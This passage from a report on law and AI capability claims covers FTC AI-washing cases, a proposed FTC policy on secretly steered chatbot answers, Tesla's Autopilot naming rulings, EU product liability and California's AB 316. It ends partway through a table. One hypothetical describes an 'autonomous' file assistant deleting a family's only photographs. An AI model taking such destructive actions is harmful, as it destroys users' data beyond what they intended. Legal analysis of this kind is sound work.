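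| Company | Claim | What was missing, according to the FTC | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | A "robot lawyer" | Any test of whether its output matched a human lawyer's | $193,000, a notice to past subscribers, and no claim to perform like a lawyer without evidence |
| Evolv | AI scanners that detect weapons and ignore harmless items | Reliable performance: scanners missed weapons in schools and flagged everyday objects | A ban on misrepresenting what the scanners can do, and a chance for some schools to cancel their contracts |
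| Workado | An AI-text detector with 98% accuracy, built on a broad range of writing | Suitable training and accuracy on general writing | No accuracy claims without reliable evidence, and an email to customers |
| Air AI | Conversational AI that could replace staff and help buyers earn large sums | Support for the earnings and performance claims | A ban on selling business opportunities, and an $18 million judgment |
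| Cox Media Group | "Active Listening", said to target advertisements using overheard conversations | The listening itself | $880,000 and a ban on misrepresenting such services |

DoNotPay called its service a "robot lawyer" and told customers that they could "sue for assault without a lawyer" and generate "perfectly valid legal documents". The nickname alone could have passed as a joke, but alongside those promises it implied a testable claim that the service did a lawyer's work about as well as a lawyer. A product's name can also imply such a claim, which is the complaint about Tesla's driver-assistance marketing.

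The FTC alleged in its 2024 complaint that DoNotPay had neither tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's nor hired or retained any lawyers. The FTC did not have to show that DoNotPay's documents were bad. The order lets DoNotPay make the comparison again if it gets the evidence. Among the FTC's AI cases, this is the closest guide to how it would treat a claim that a model "reasons like an expert". OpenAI and Anthropic also compare AI with human workers in their capability thresholds, but they decide for themselves whether a model matches those workers, whereas DoNotPay needed evidence for the claim as its customers would understand it.

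The word at issue in Evolv's case was "detect". A scanner with a higher sensitivity setting finds more weapons but also stops more people carrying laptops and water bottles, so a seller who promises both to catch weapons and to ignore harmless items has to show that the scanner does both at the same setting. Otherwise the seller could truthfully quote the detection rate from one setting and the false-alarm rate from another. According to the FTC's complaint, a scanner at a school missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and a student was then stabbed with it.

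Workado's case concerned its detector's claimed accuracy and the data used to train it. The company said it had developed the detector using material such as blog posts and Wikipedia entries, and that this made it more accurate for ordinary users. According to DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, the FTC alleged that the model's training had mainly prepared it to classify academic writing. The FTC's complaint cited independent testing that found 53% accuracy on general text, barely better than chance. The case illustrates the gap between validation and verification in technical standards, since the detector may have worked well on the texts its makers had in mind, but the company sold it for other texts.

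Even a true figure of 98% would have needed explaining, because a teacher could easily have understood "98% accurate" to mean that only one flag in fifty would be wrong. If a teacher checks 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100, and the detector is right 98% of the time on both kinds, it flags 98 of the AI essays and 18 of the 900 that students wrote themselves. Roughly one in six of its flags would then be wrong.

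The FTC also challenged IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, over its claim that it had trained its system on millions of faces. According to the FTC, the images came from only about 100,000 people, and the company had used software to create variants. Claims about training data are easier to check than claims about ability, because the company's records show what data it used.

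Air AI sold its software to small businesses and entrepreneurs. The FTC's case against it was mainly about money, although the claim that the software could replace staff drew attention. DiResta reports that the FTC alleged false promises of substantial income, false promises about refunds, and unsupported claims about performance. The FTC brought a similar case against FBA Machine, which guaranteed income from online shops that used "AI-powered" software. The FTC alleged that consumers lost more than $15 million. Neither case shows how much evidence a company would need if it claimed only that its AI could do a receptionist's job.

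"Active Listening" is the simplest example of AI washing in the group. Cox Media Group and two smaller companies, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, sold it as a service that picked up conversations through people's smart devices and used them to target advertisements. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data, so the case did not depend on what "listening" means for a machine. The companies instead bought lists of email addresses from data brokers and resold them at a large markup. The FTC also said they falsely claimed that consumers had agreed to the listening. The two smaller companies agreed to pay $25,000 each under the proposed orders.

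### Rytr and the limits of the FTC's power

Rytr sold a writing tool that could produce customer reviews, among other things. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the company gave users the means to write deceptive reviews and that the service was unfair. Rytr agreed to an order that barred it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

The FTC set aside its order against Rytr on 22 December 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan had already directed the agency to review past orders and seek to change or drop any that unduly burdened AI innovation. According to DiResta, the FTC concluded that the complaint did not describe a violation of Section 5 because it did not allege that Rytr wrote deceptive marketing itself, that its product was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr knew or had reason to know that users would break the law with it.

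Unlike the DoNotPay case, the Rytr complaint was based on what other people might do with the tool, not on anything Rytr had said about it. DiResta describes the result as a "dual approach", in which the FTC has pulled back from regulating what AI products can do but still pursues companies that misdescribe them. The FTC can now often act against an AI company only because of its advertising, so a company that makes few specific promises faces less risk.

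### Pieces Technologies and the meaning of a metric

The FTC's orders usually require evidence for a claim. In September 2024 Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, that also required it to explain what its numbers meant. Pieces sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarised patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a statement that an AI system makes up, such as a diagnosis the patient never had. The state's Attorney General alleged that Pieces's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied breaking the law, and the settlement included no fine.

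If Pieces advertises such a metric, it must either disclose clearly what the metric means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor to check its claims. The company must also tell customers about harmful uses of its products that it knows of or could reasonably discover.

A hospital can't make sense of the number without knowing what makes a hallucination "severe", whether the 100,000 are summaries, sentences or patients, and who looked for the errors. The answers also affect how much evidence the claim would need. If the unit is a summary, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. At five minutes each, that would take one person more than twelve years of full-time work. A company could reach a figure like this more cheaply by having software do the checking, but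 the figure's accuracy would then depend on how many errors the software missed.

Texas let the company define "severe hallucination" but required it to publish the definition, so a hospital can see it before buying. Two companies can still define the term differently, though, and the one with the looser definition will have the better-looking number.

### The proposed policy statement on "accuracy"

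In the cases above, the FTC started with a company's statement about its own product. On 1 July 2026 it asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that would go much further (FTC, 2026). It had voted 2–0 to publish the proposal, which a presidential order of December 2025 required. The proposal responds to a concern that AI companies may secretly steer their systems' answers towards ideological goals.

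The proposal bases its case for liability on general marketing. It uses slogans from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including "Meet your thinking partner", as evidence that AI companies have promised the public, openly or by implication, the best answers their technology and resources allow. It argues that consumers therefore expect answers free from hidden objectives, and cites a report that more than 90% of the time, users accept AI answers without checking them. It treats that expectation as material and concludes that a company that steers its system towards an undisclosed goal is probably deceiving its customers, whatever its motive.

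A company could protect itself with a clear and prominent disclosure. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) notes that the company would have to repeat the disclosure. The FTC would not accept a sentence buried in the terms of service.

The FTC accepts some limits. DiResta points out that a wrong answer would not by itself be deceptive, unless the company had misrepresented how often its system makes mistakes or had designed it to pursue some other goal. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, the FTC also recognises in its draft that users expect a chatbot to balance accuracy against aims such as brevity and clarity, and may even ask for something untrue.

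Critics object most to the first step. Sayyed argues that much of the quoted marketing is puffery, and that the FTC's 1983 policy requires outside evidence, such as consumer surveys, when an implied claim isn't clear from the advertisement. The FTC would need this evidence for each company. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation make a similar point about the quotations. xAI advertised a "truth-seeking AI companion", while Anthropic advertised a system trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". These are different promises, and a customer may choose a product because of the difference.

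Sayyed notes that the 90% figure shows how far people rely on the answers, not what they believe about how a company trained its system. People who never check an answer might still expect the company to have balanced accuracy against safety and the law. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) adds that the proposal doesn't identify any false advertisement or deceived consumer.

The meaning of "accuracy" is also disputed. Zweifel-Keegan asks whether a model should be faithful to its training data, which may be skewed, or to the world. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC has misunderstood both the word and how companies build AI systems. People can check a date or a dosage, but Sayyed points out that a request for marriage advice has no single accurate answer. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination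 Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, rejects the idea that removing bias from a system makes it less accurate.

Several critics also see a threat to free speech. Public Knowledge and its partners argue that a developer's training choices are a form of expression, and that the proposal would turn a rule about honest advertising into one about product design. Techdirt recalls that in 2004 the FTC declined to challenge Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced", because it would have had to evaluate the news itself. Sayyed adds that the draft's examples all point in one political direction. The draft treats undisclosed efforts to promote "equity" as suspect but exempts some refusals to answer, although both can keep users from getting what they asked for.

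The FTC's underlying principle is easier to defend than the way the proposal applies it. A shopping assistant that secretly favoured sellers in return for payment would mislead customers even if the company had never used the word "accurate". Sayyed agrees that a hidden and material gap between what a company tells people and what its system is designed to do can be deceptive. But the proposal uses a few slogans to infer that a whole industry has made the same promise, without the kind of evidence the FTC demands from advertisers.

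The proposal would have limited legal force even if the FTC adopted it. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes a policy statement as normally the least binding guidance an agency can give. Companies would learn what the FTC intends to challenge, but courts would still decide what Section 5 means. The FTC also suggests that Section 5 overrides conflicting state laws. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the FTC criticises both the AI law that Colorado had already repealed and its narrower replacement. Sayyed replies that a company could obey both state and federal law by following the state's rules and disclosing that it does so.

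The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was open for comment until 31 July. At the end of August the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed it as a proposal with no effective date, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

### Words the cases have not reached

None of the FTC cases described here depended on a claim of "reasoning" or "understanding". Public Knowledge and its partners list the claims in the FTC's AI cases as the accuracy of a text detector, a chatbot's ability to replace a lawyer, the performance of facial recognition and weapon scanners, and the earnings promised to buyers of conversational AI. Unlike "our model reasons", each of these claims can be checked against a number, a profession or a physical result.

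The FTC could still apply its method to such a claim, but it would have difficulty showing what buyers think the word means, because a company could reply that "reasoning model" is an accurate technical label. The FTC would probably need a survey. If many buyers believed that the intermediate text shows how the model reached its answer, the company would need evidence that it does, and research on reasoning text suggests that such evidence would be hard to find. The FTC's task would be easier if a company labelled the text "how we worked out your answer", because that claim would be express.

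How the law treats "understands" would likewise depend on the word's object. "Understands you" is probably puffery, but "understands your contract" suggests that the software can answer questions about the contract correctly, perhaps every time. Mancoridis and colleagues found that models could explain a concept and then fail to use it, so a few good explanations would not be enough evidence for the stronger reading.

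Proving that either word is material might be simpler. If a company charges more for its "reasoning" model than for an otherwise comparable one, the 1983 policy lets the FTC use the price difference as evidence that buyers care about the feature. The FTC may still hesitate to bring such a case, because it looks closely before challenging claims about cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves. A chatbot subscription is fairly cheap, but users can't easily tell whether its tax or medical advice is right.

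## Driver-assistance names and their effect on users and liability

Disputes over capability words in driving automation have already reached court. Engineers agreed on definitions, but carmakers chose names that didn't follow them. Researchers asked drivers what they thought the names meant, and regulators and a jury then dealt with the consequences. Most of the disputes involve Tesla, which sold driver-assistance software as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving".

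### Who has to watch the road

The engineers' vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016. It sorts driving automation into six levels:

| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving, though it may warn the driver or brake in an emergency | The driver |
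| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | The system, but a person must take over when it asks |
| 4 | Drives in certain conditions and needs nobody to take over | The system |
| 5 | Drives in all conditions | The system |

The biggest change for a driver comes between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car may steer, brake and accelerate for an hour without help, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time.

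J3016 classifies a feature by how its maker designed it to divide the work of driving between person and machine. The levels don't measure how well the machine does its part, so a system that makes a serious mistake every 100 miles and one that makes a mistake every 100,000 miles can both be at Level 2.

J3016 avoids "autonomous" and "self-driving", the words that carmakers like best. According to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021), the drafters rejected "autonomous" because the public, state laws and the industry all use it differently, and "self-driving" because people apply it to systems with different abilities. ANSI (2018) adds that even a highly independent vehicle may depend on communication with the outside world. The drafters also classify features rather than whole vehicles, because one car can have several features at different levels.

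Autopilot and the Full Self-Driving software that Tesla sells to owners are Level 2 systems. Tesla's robotaxi service doesn't change the level of the owners' software.

### What drivers take the names to mean

The best-known evidence on names is now old. It comes from a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 US drivers for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reported in *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020). Interviewers named five Level 2 systems, but not their makers, and asked what a driver could safely do while each was on. The names were Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist (InsideEVs, *IIHS: Consumers Can Overestimate Driver-Assist Like Tesla's Autopilot*).

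In one survey of drivers, 48% of those asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% for Nissan's ProPilot Assist and 27% for Cadillac's Super Cruise. With Autopilot on, 6% thought a nap would be safe, compared with 3% for the other systems. Each driver was asked about two of five system names, chosen at random, so each name drew about 800 answers. The gap between Autopilot and ProPilot Assist was 15 percentage points, and chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5 points between two groups of that size.

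IIHS concluded in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* that some names overstate what the systems can do, and singled out Autopilot. But many participants had probably heard of Autopilot before the interview, so their answers may reflect news reports or Tesla's reputation as well as the name. Names can also understate what a system can do. Cadillac designed Super Cruise for hands-free driving on certain roads, so the 27% of participants who thought hands-free driving was safe with it were right about those roads, provided that the driver kept watching the road.

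The survey measured beliefs, but a driver's behaviour also depends on experience. If a system needs the driver's help once every 2,000 miles on average, someone who commutes 20 miles a day would typically go 100 days without having to help, and might stop paying attention whatever the system is called.

Experiments on names for AI systems in general have had mixed results. Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, described automated decision-making systems to 397 participants in one study and 622 in another, using terms such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The choice of term changed how complex people thought a system was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it.

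Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested human-like language more directly. They randomly assigned 954 people to read either human-like or plainer descriptions of fictitious AI systems. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the systems described in human-like language. If half the participants saw each version, a simple comparison would usually have detected a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, so a large overall effect is unlikely. Trust seemed to depend more on the combination of product type and type of human-like language, so the overall average could hide opposite effects for different products.

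These results don't contradict the IIHS survey, because a name could mislead people about what they have to do while a system is on without changing how much they trust it. That misunderstanding matters more to a safety regulator than a change in trust, and a question about trust wouldn't measure it. All three studies predate the AI products of 2025 and 2026, so they are weak evidence of how people read AI marketing now.

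### California's case against "Autopilot"

Section 24011.5 of the California Vehicle Code, in force since 2023, bars carmakers and dealers from giving a Level 2 feature a misleading name. A name is misleading if it would lead a reasonable person to believe that the car is autonomous or that the feature does something it doesn't. Sellers must also give buyers a separate notice of what the feature can and can't do.

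The statute uses the definition of Level 2 in the April 2021 edition of SAE's J3016. This gave a voluntary technical document legal force, but because the statute specifies one edition, later revisions don't automatically change the law. The naming rule covers only Level 2, so a carmaker that called a Level 1 cruise control "self-driving" would be subject to general advertising law instead.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, had already started its case against Tesla under older rules on misleading advertisements. California DMV's *Accusation* (2022) challenged the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", along with Tesla's statement that the system could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla's website carried a disclaimer that the features needed active supervision and did not make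 the car autonomous. The DMV argued that the disclaimer contradicted the names and did not stop them from being misleading. The FTC similarly treats accurate small print under a false headline.

An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* reports that the judge found a different fault with each name. The judge considered "Autopilot" ambiguous rather than clearly false. Tesla argued that an aircraft's autopilot does most of the flying but still needs a pilot. The judge found that a reasonable person could still believe that a car on Autopilot doesn't need constant attention, and placed the name in a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". Pilots learn an autopilot's limits in training, but most car buyers know only the everyday meaning of the word.

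The judge called "Full Self-Driving Capability" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name literally, which is close to calling it puffery. That argument is hard to make for an optional feature that once cost $8,000, because buyers presumably thought they were paying for something specific. Tesla also said its sentence about trips with "no action required" described its plans, but the sentence was in the present tense.

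The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department accepted the judge's findings on 16 December 2025 but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended.

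The order therefore applied to the more defensible of the two names. Tesla had already changed the other to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and the DMV accepted the change. The new name still contradicts itself taken literally, since a car that needs supervision doesn't fully drive itself. But anyone who sees the new name also sees the qualification, whereas people could see the old name without seeing the disclaimer on the website.

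Tesla complied and stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, as the California DMV confirmed on 17 February in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla had discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the US and Canada in January, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing* (2026). That left Full Self-Driving, at $99 a month, as the main option for owners who wanted such features, so Tesla may also have had commercial reasons for dropping Autopilot.

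### Tesla's defence

Tesla also sued the DMV in February 2026 to overturn the ruling. According to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, Tesla argues that its marketing and manuals repeatedly state that the systems are not autonomous and need constant supervision, and that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing these warnings. Tesla also argues that the DMV has no evidence that the names actually confused any Californian consumers.

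The point about warnings is stronger than the point about the lack of confused witnesses. A warning on the screen each time a driver turns on a feature reaches people more reliably than a sentence at the bottom of a web page, and an owner who has read it many times is unlikely to think the car needs no supervision. But the warning does less for a shopper who chooses a Tesla because of the feature's name. The lack of confused witnesses matters less because the DMV's case rested on what a reasonable person would believe, and the judge had considered surveys of people who had seen the claims.

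In its defence, Tesla had also invoked freedom of speech in 2023 and argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). A regulator's silence doesn't affect what buyers understand a name to mean, but it can give a company some reason to think the name is lawful. The delay was also bad for the public, because Tesla had been using "Autopilot" for 11 years when the DMV ruled against it.

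### How the name became evidence in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

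In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible and ordered it to pay $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had won an earlier trial over a fatal crash, where it argued that the driver had been drinking and that there was no evidence Autopilot was on (Fortune, 2023).

The Benavides plaintiffs' claims were about the product's design and the adequacy of its warnings. The name "Autopilot" was evidence, and the plaintiffs did not have to prove that it was a false advertisement. According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, their lead lawyer told the jury in closing arguments that choosing the name showed that Tesla was willing to mislead people. The jury also heard statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. A jury might use such evidence to decide whether Tesla should have expected drivers to stop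 paying attention, or whether it deserved punishment.

Nobody can tell from the verdict how much the name mattered. The IIHS survey shows why it would be difficult to prove that a name caused a particular crash. If 48% of people think hands-free driving is safe with "Autopilot" and 33% think so with "ProPilot Assist", then, assuming the name never makes anyone more careful, the more ambitious name accounts for 15 of every 48 people who hold the belief, or about 31%. The other 69% would have believed the same about ProPilot Assist. A civil plaintiff usually has to show that something is more likely than not, so these figures alone wouldn't be enough to show that the name caused one driver's mistake.

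Tesla's main defence was to blame the driver. In a post-trial motion, it argued that it had no duty to warn, that it had given extensive warnings anyway, and that no lack of warning had caused the crash. It also said the judge should not have let the jury hear Musk's statements. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that this was the first such case with a third-party victim. Benavides Leon had never agreed to supervise the car and had no reason to read its manual, so a defence based on what Tesla told its customers was weaker against her family than it would have been against McGee.

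Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, and Tesla appealed. Several business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which objected to what it saw as a new duty to fit cars with non-standard features. The Chamber lists the appeal as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $129 million if the court counted only Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation.

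Tushnet (2025), in *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, describes a ruling that allowed some California buyers and lessees to sue Tesla as a group over its self-driving claims. The plaintiff could show that the whole group had been exposed to a statement on Tesla's website about the cars' hardware, but could not show this for a statement about a cross-country drive. Exposure should be easier to show when buyers sue together over a product's name, because everyone who buys the product sees the name.

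### Reserving words in advance

California took more than four years to go from its first investigation to a decision on two driver-assistance names. Other governments have tried to decide in advance which words carmakers can use in advertisements.

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the self-driving test only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or monitoring it in order to intervene immediately, so a Level 2 car can't pass. The Act lets ministers reserve words and symbols for vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving, and makes it an offence to use them to promote any other vehicle. It is also an offence to promote a vehicle in a way that is likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

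In March 2025, three people died in a crash in China in a Xiaomi car whose driver-assistance system had been on until seconds before the impact. Reuters reported in April that, after the crash, China's industry ministry had told carmakers to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements for driver assistance. Tesla had already renamed Full Self-Driving "Intelligent Assisted Driving" in China in March (Stumpf, 2025, *Tesla Ordered To Rename Autopilot Or Face Sales Suspension In California*).

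| Place | When someone decides what the word may describe | What the regulator has to show |
|---|---|---|
| California | After the company has used it | That the name would mislead a reasonable person |
| UK, for reserved terms | Before, when ministers list the word | That a company used a listed word for an unauthorised vehicle |
| China | Before, when the ministry instructs carmakers | That a carmaker used a term the ministry had ruled out |

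With a list, the regulator does not have to prove what buyers think. But companies can invent names faster than officials can list them, and a list containing only "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous" would not cover "Autopilot". The second British offence helps with this, but it again depends on what people understand.

Regulators can also use a company's need for approval to influence what it calls its product. The Dutch authorities approved a restricted version of Tesla's system in April 2026 and stated that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving". Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, reports that Germany called the name misleading. By October Tesla was using "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites while it sought approval in more countries, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding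 to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Tesla kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its US website. Tesla could evidently sell a Level 2 system under a plain name, and did so where a regulator could otherwise keep the product off the road.

### What carries over to general-purpose AI

The findings about names and disclaimers largely apply to other AI products. If a company sells an "AI accountant" but its terms of service require a person to check every answer, the DMV's argument about Tesla's website would also apply. A qualification in the product's name, such as "AI accountant (supervised)", would be clumsy but harder to miss.

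J3016's approach could also be useful for other AI software, because engineers could agree on who has to watch the road without agreeing on whether a car "understands" it. A developer of tax software could state whether a person must check every answer, must be available when the software asks for help, or need not check at all. J3016 classifies features rather than whole vehicles, so a similar scheme could classify a chatbot one way for drafting emails and another way for tax returns.

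However, California could write a short naming law only because SAE had already defined Level 2, and no technical standard sets such levels for general-purpose AI. Supervision is also harder to define for general-purpose AI. Licensed drivers have shown that they can drive, so a carmaker can reasonably ask them to watch the road. Many people buy tax advice because they couldn't check it themselves, so telling them to supervise tax software would give them a duty they can't perform.

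Harm from AI advice is often harder to see than harm from a car crash. A crash has a time and place, and the car may record what its software was doing. A wrong answer about tax may cost someone money without their knowing, or they may find out years later, after the company has replaced the model. Courts and regulators will therefore miss some of these mistakes, and will have less evidence of what the user believed when they relied on the answer.

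## How courts use capability words to assign liability

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the name "Autopilot" was one piece of evidence among many. Other lawsuits depend more directly on a capability word because it describes what a seller promised, what an investor relied on or what event ends a payment.

| Kind of case | Where the word appears | Who interprets it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
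| US warranty or failure to warn | Advertisements, names and instructions | A judge, then often a jury | Whether the product broke a promise or needed a better warning |
| EU product liability | The product's presentation | A national court, guided by the Court of Justice | Whether the product was defective |
| Investor claim | Company filings, websites and sales pitches | The regulator first, then a judge or jury | Whether the company misled investors |
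| Copyright | The judge's own account of training | A judge | Whether the developer needed permission |
| Private contract | The contract | The parties, or a panel or court | Who gets the technology and the money |

### Promises and warnings in US product cases

Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted, a seller gives an express warranty by making a factual statement about goods that becomes part of the bargain. The seller doesn't have to use the word "warranty" or intend to give one. Opinion and general praise don't create a warranty, much like puffery in advertising law. A buyer has to show that the product didn't match the statement, but doesn't have to show that the seller was careless or dishonest.

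If a company promised that its tax software gave "correct answers to 98% of tax questions", a buyer who could show that the real figure was 80% would have a good warranty claim. A claim that the software "reasons like an expert" would be a weaker basis for a case, because a judge could treat it as praise and dismiss the case before a jury heard it. A seller usually can't cancel a clear factual promise with a general disclaimer, but it can often use the contract to limit what it has to pay, so even a buyer who wins may recover little. Courts have also disagreed about whether software counts as "goods".

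In a claim for failure to warn, the injured person argues that a reasonable warning would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A strong capability word makes this easier to argue, because people who expect expert judgement are less likely to check the system's answers. If a developer described a weakness to researchers in a system card but left it out of the instructions for ordinary users, it would struggle to argue that it did not know about the risk.

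Product liability claims require a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed claims against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

### What makes AI "defective" in the EU

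The EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, replaces rules from 1985 and expressly treats software as a product. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider its "presentation", including its labelling and instructions. A capability word in the presentation can therefore raise the level of safety that the manufacturer has to provide.

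According to the directive's recitals, whether a product is defective depends on its safety, not its fitness for use, so software isn't defective merely because it disappoints its users. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover financial loss alone, so someone who paid too much tax because of bad AI advice would need a different kind of claim.

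An assistant that tidies files on a home computer could fall under the directive. Suppose its maker advertises it as "fully autonomous" and the assistant deletes a family's only copies of their photographs. The family could argue that the phrase led the public to expect the assistant to work safely unsupervised. The maker might point to an instruction to check every deletion, but a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The California regulator made a similar argument about Tesla's disclaimer. A court could still reduce the compensation if the family had carelessly ignored the instruction.

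The rules on evidence may help claimants more than any argument about words. Once a claimant shows that their claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the records behind a phrase such as "rigorously tested". If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that a defect is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works, and the company can try to rebut the presumption.

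A manufacturer that designs an AI system able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific knowledge available at the time, but it is not enough that the company itself didn't know. A published system card that described the same behaviour in a similar model would be strong evidence against this defence.

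### A start date that changed by a day

The directive applies to products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026. In May, the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date from 9 December. The old rules still cover products marketed earlier, but the law treats an AI system as a new product once its manufacturer substantially modifies it through an update or it changes substantially through continuous learning. A chatbot released in November 2026 could therefore come under the new rules after a major update.

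EU countries have to write the directive into their own law by 9 December, and many have been slow. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that, less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had draft laws, and five had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that, five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament.

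Delay in turning a directive into national law matters because a directive binds governments, and people generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. An Austrian court would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but it couldn't simply apply rules that parliament had not passed.

Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than the directive's "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier for claimants to rely on a presumption. The directive does not expressly allow countries to vary this threshold, so courts may have to decide whether the different wording is lawful. EU politicians also disagree about whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

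### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has taken a narrower approach, banning a single argument. Under its *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant in a civil lawsuit who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The statute doesn't define "autonomously". Its definition of AI, which resembles the one in the EU's AI Act, describes a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". Some autonomy is therefore part of what makes a system AI, and a defendant can't use that autonomy as an excuse, so courts have less need to decide how autonomous a particular system was.

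According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the defence was theoretical, did not appear to have been used in California and would probably have failed. But the law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers have tried it. The committee's best example was a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for wrong information from its website's chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument as "a remarkable submission".

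TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill would stop defendants from raising foreseeability and user error and could make companies liable for any harm linked to AI. The committee replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability. The final law addresses much of the objection by expressly letting defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault.

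These exceptions leave defendants considerable room to contest liability. A company can't argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue, with much of the same evidence, that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. The second argument is better for accountability because it directs attention to what the company knew and what precautions it took. It also makes the company's own capability claims relevant. A developer that wrote before release that it could not rule out automated cyberattacks would struggle to persuade a jury that one was unforeseeable.

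### What companies tell investors

Investors can lose money because of an AI claim even if the product never injures anyone. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices investment markets, has brought several cases of AI washing:

| Company | Claim | What the SEC found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
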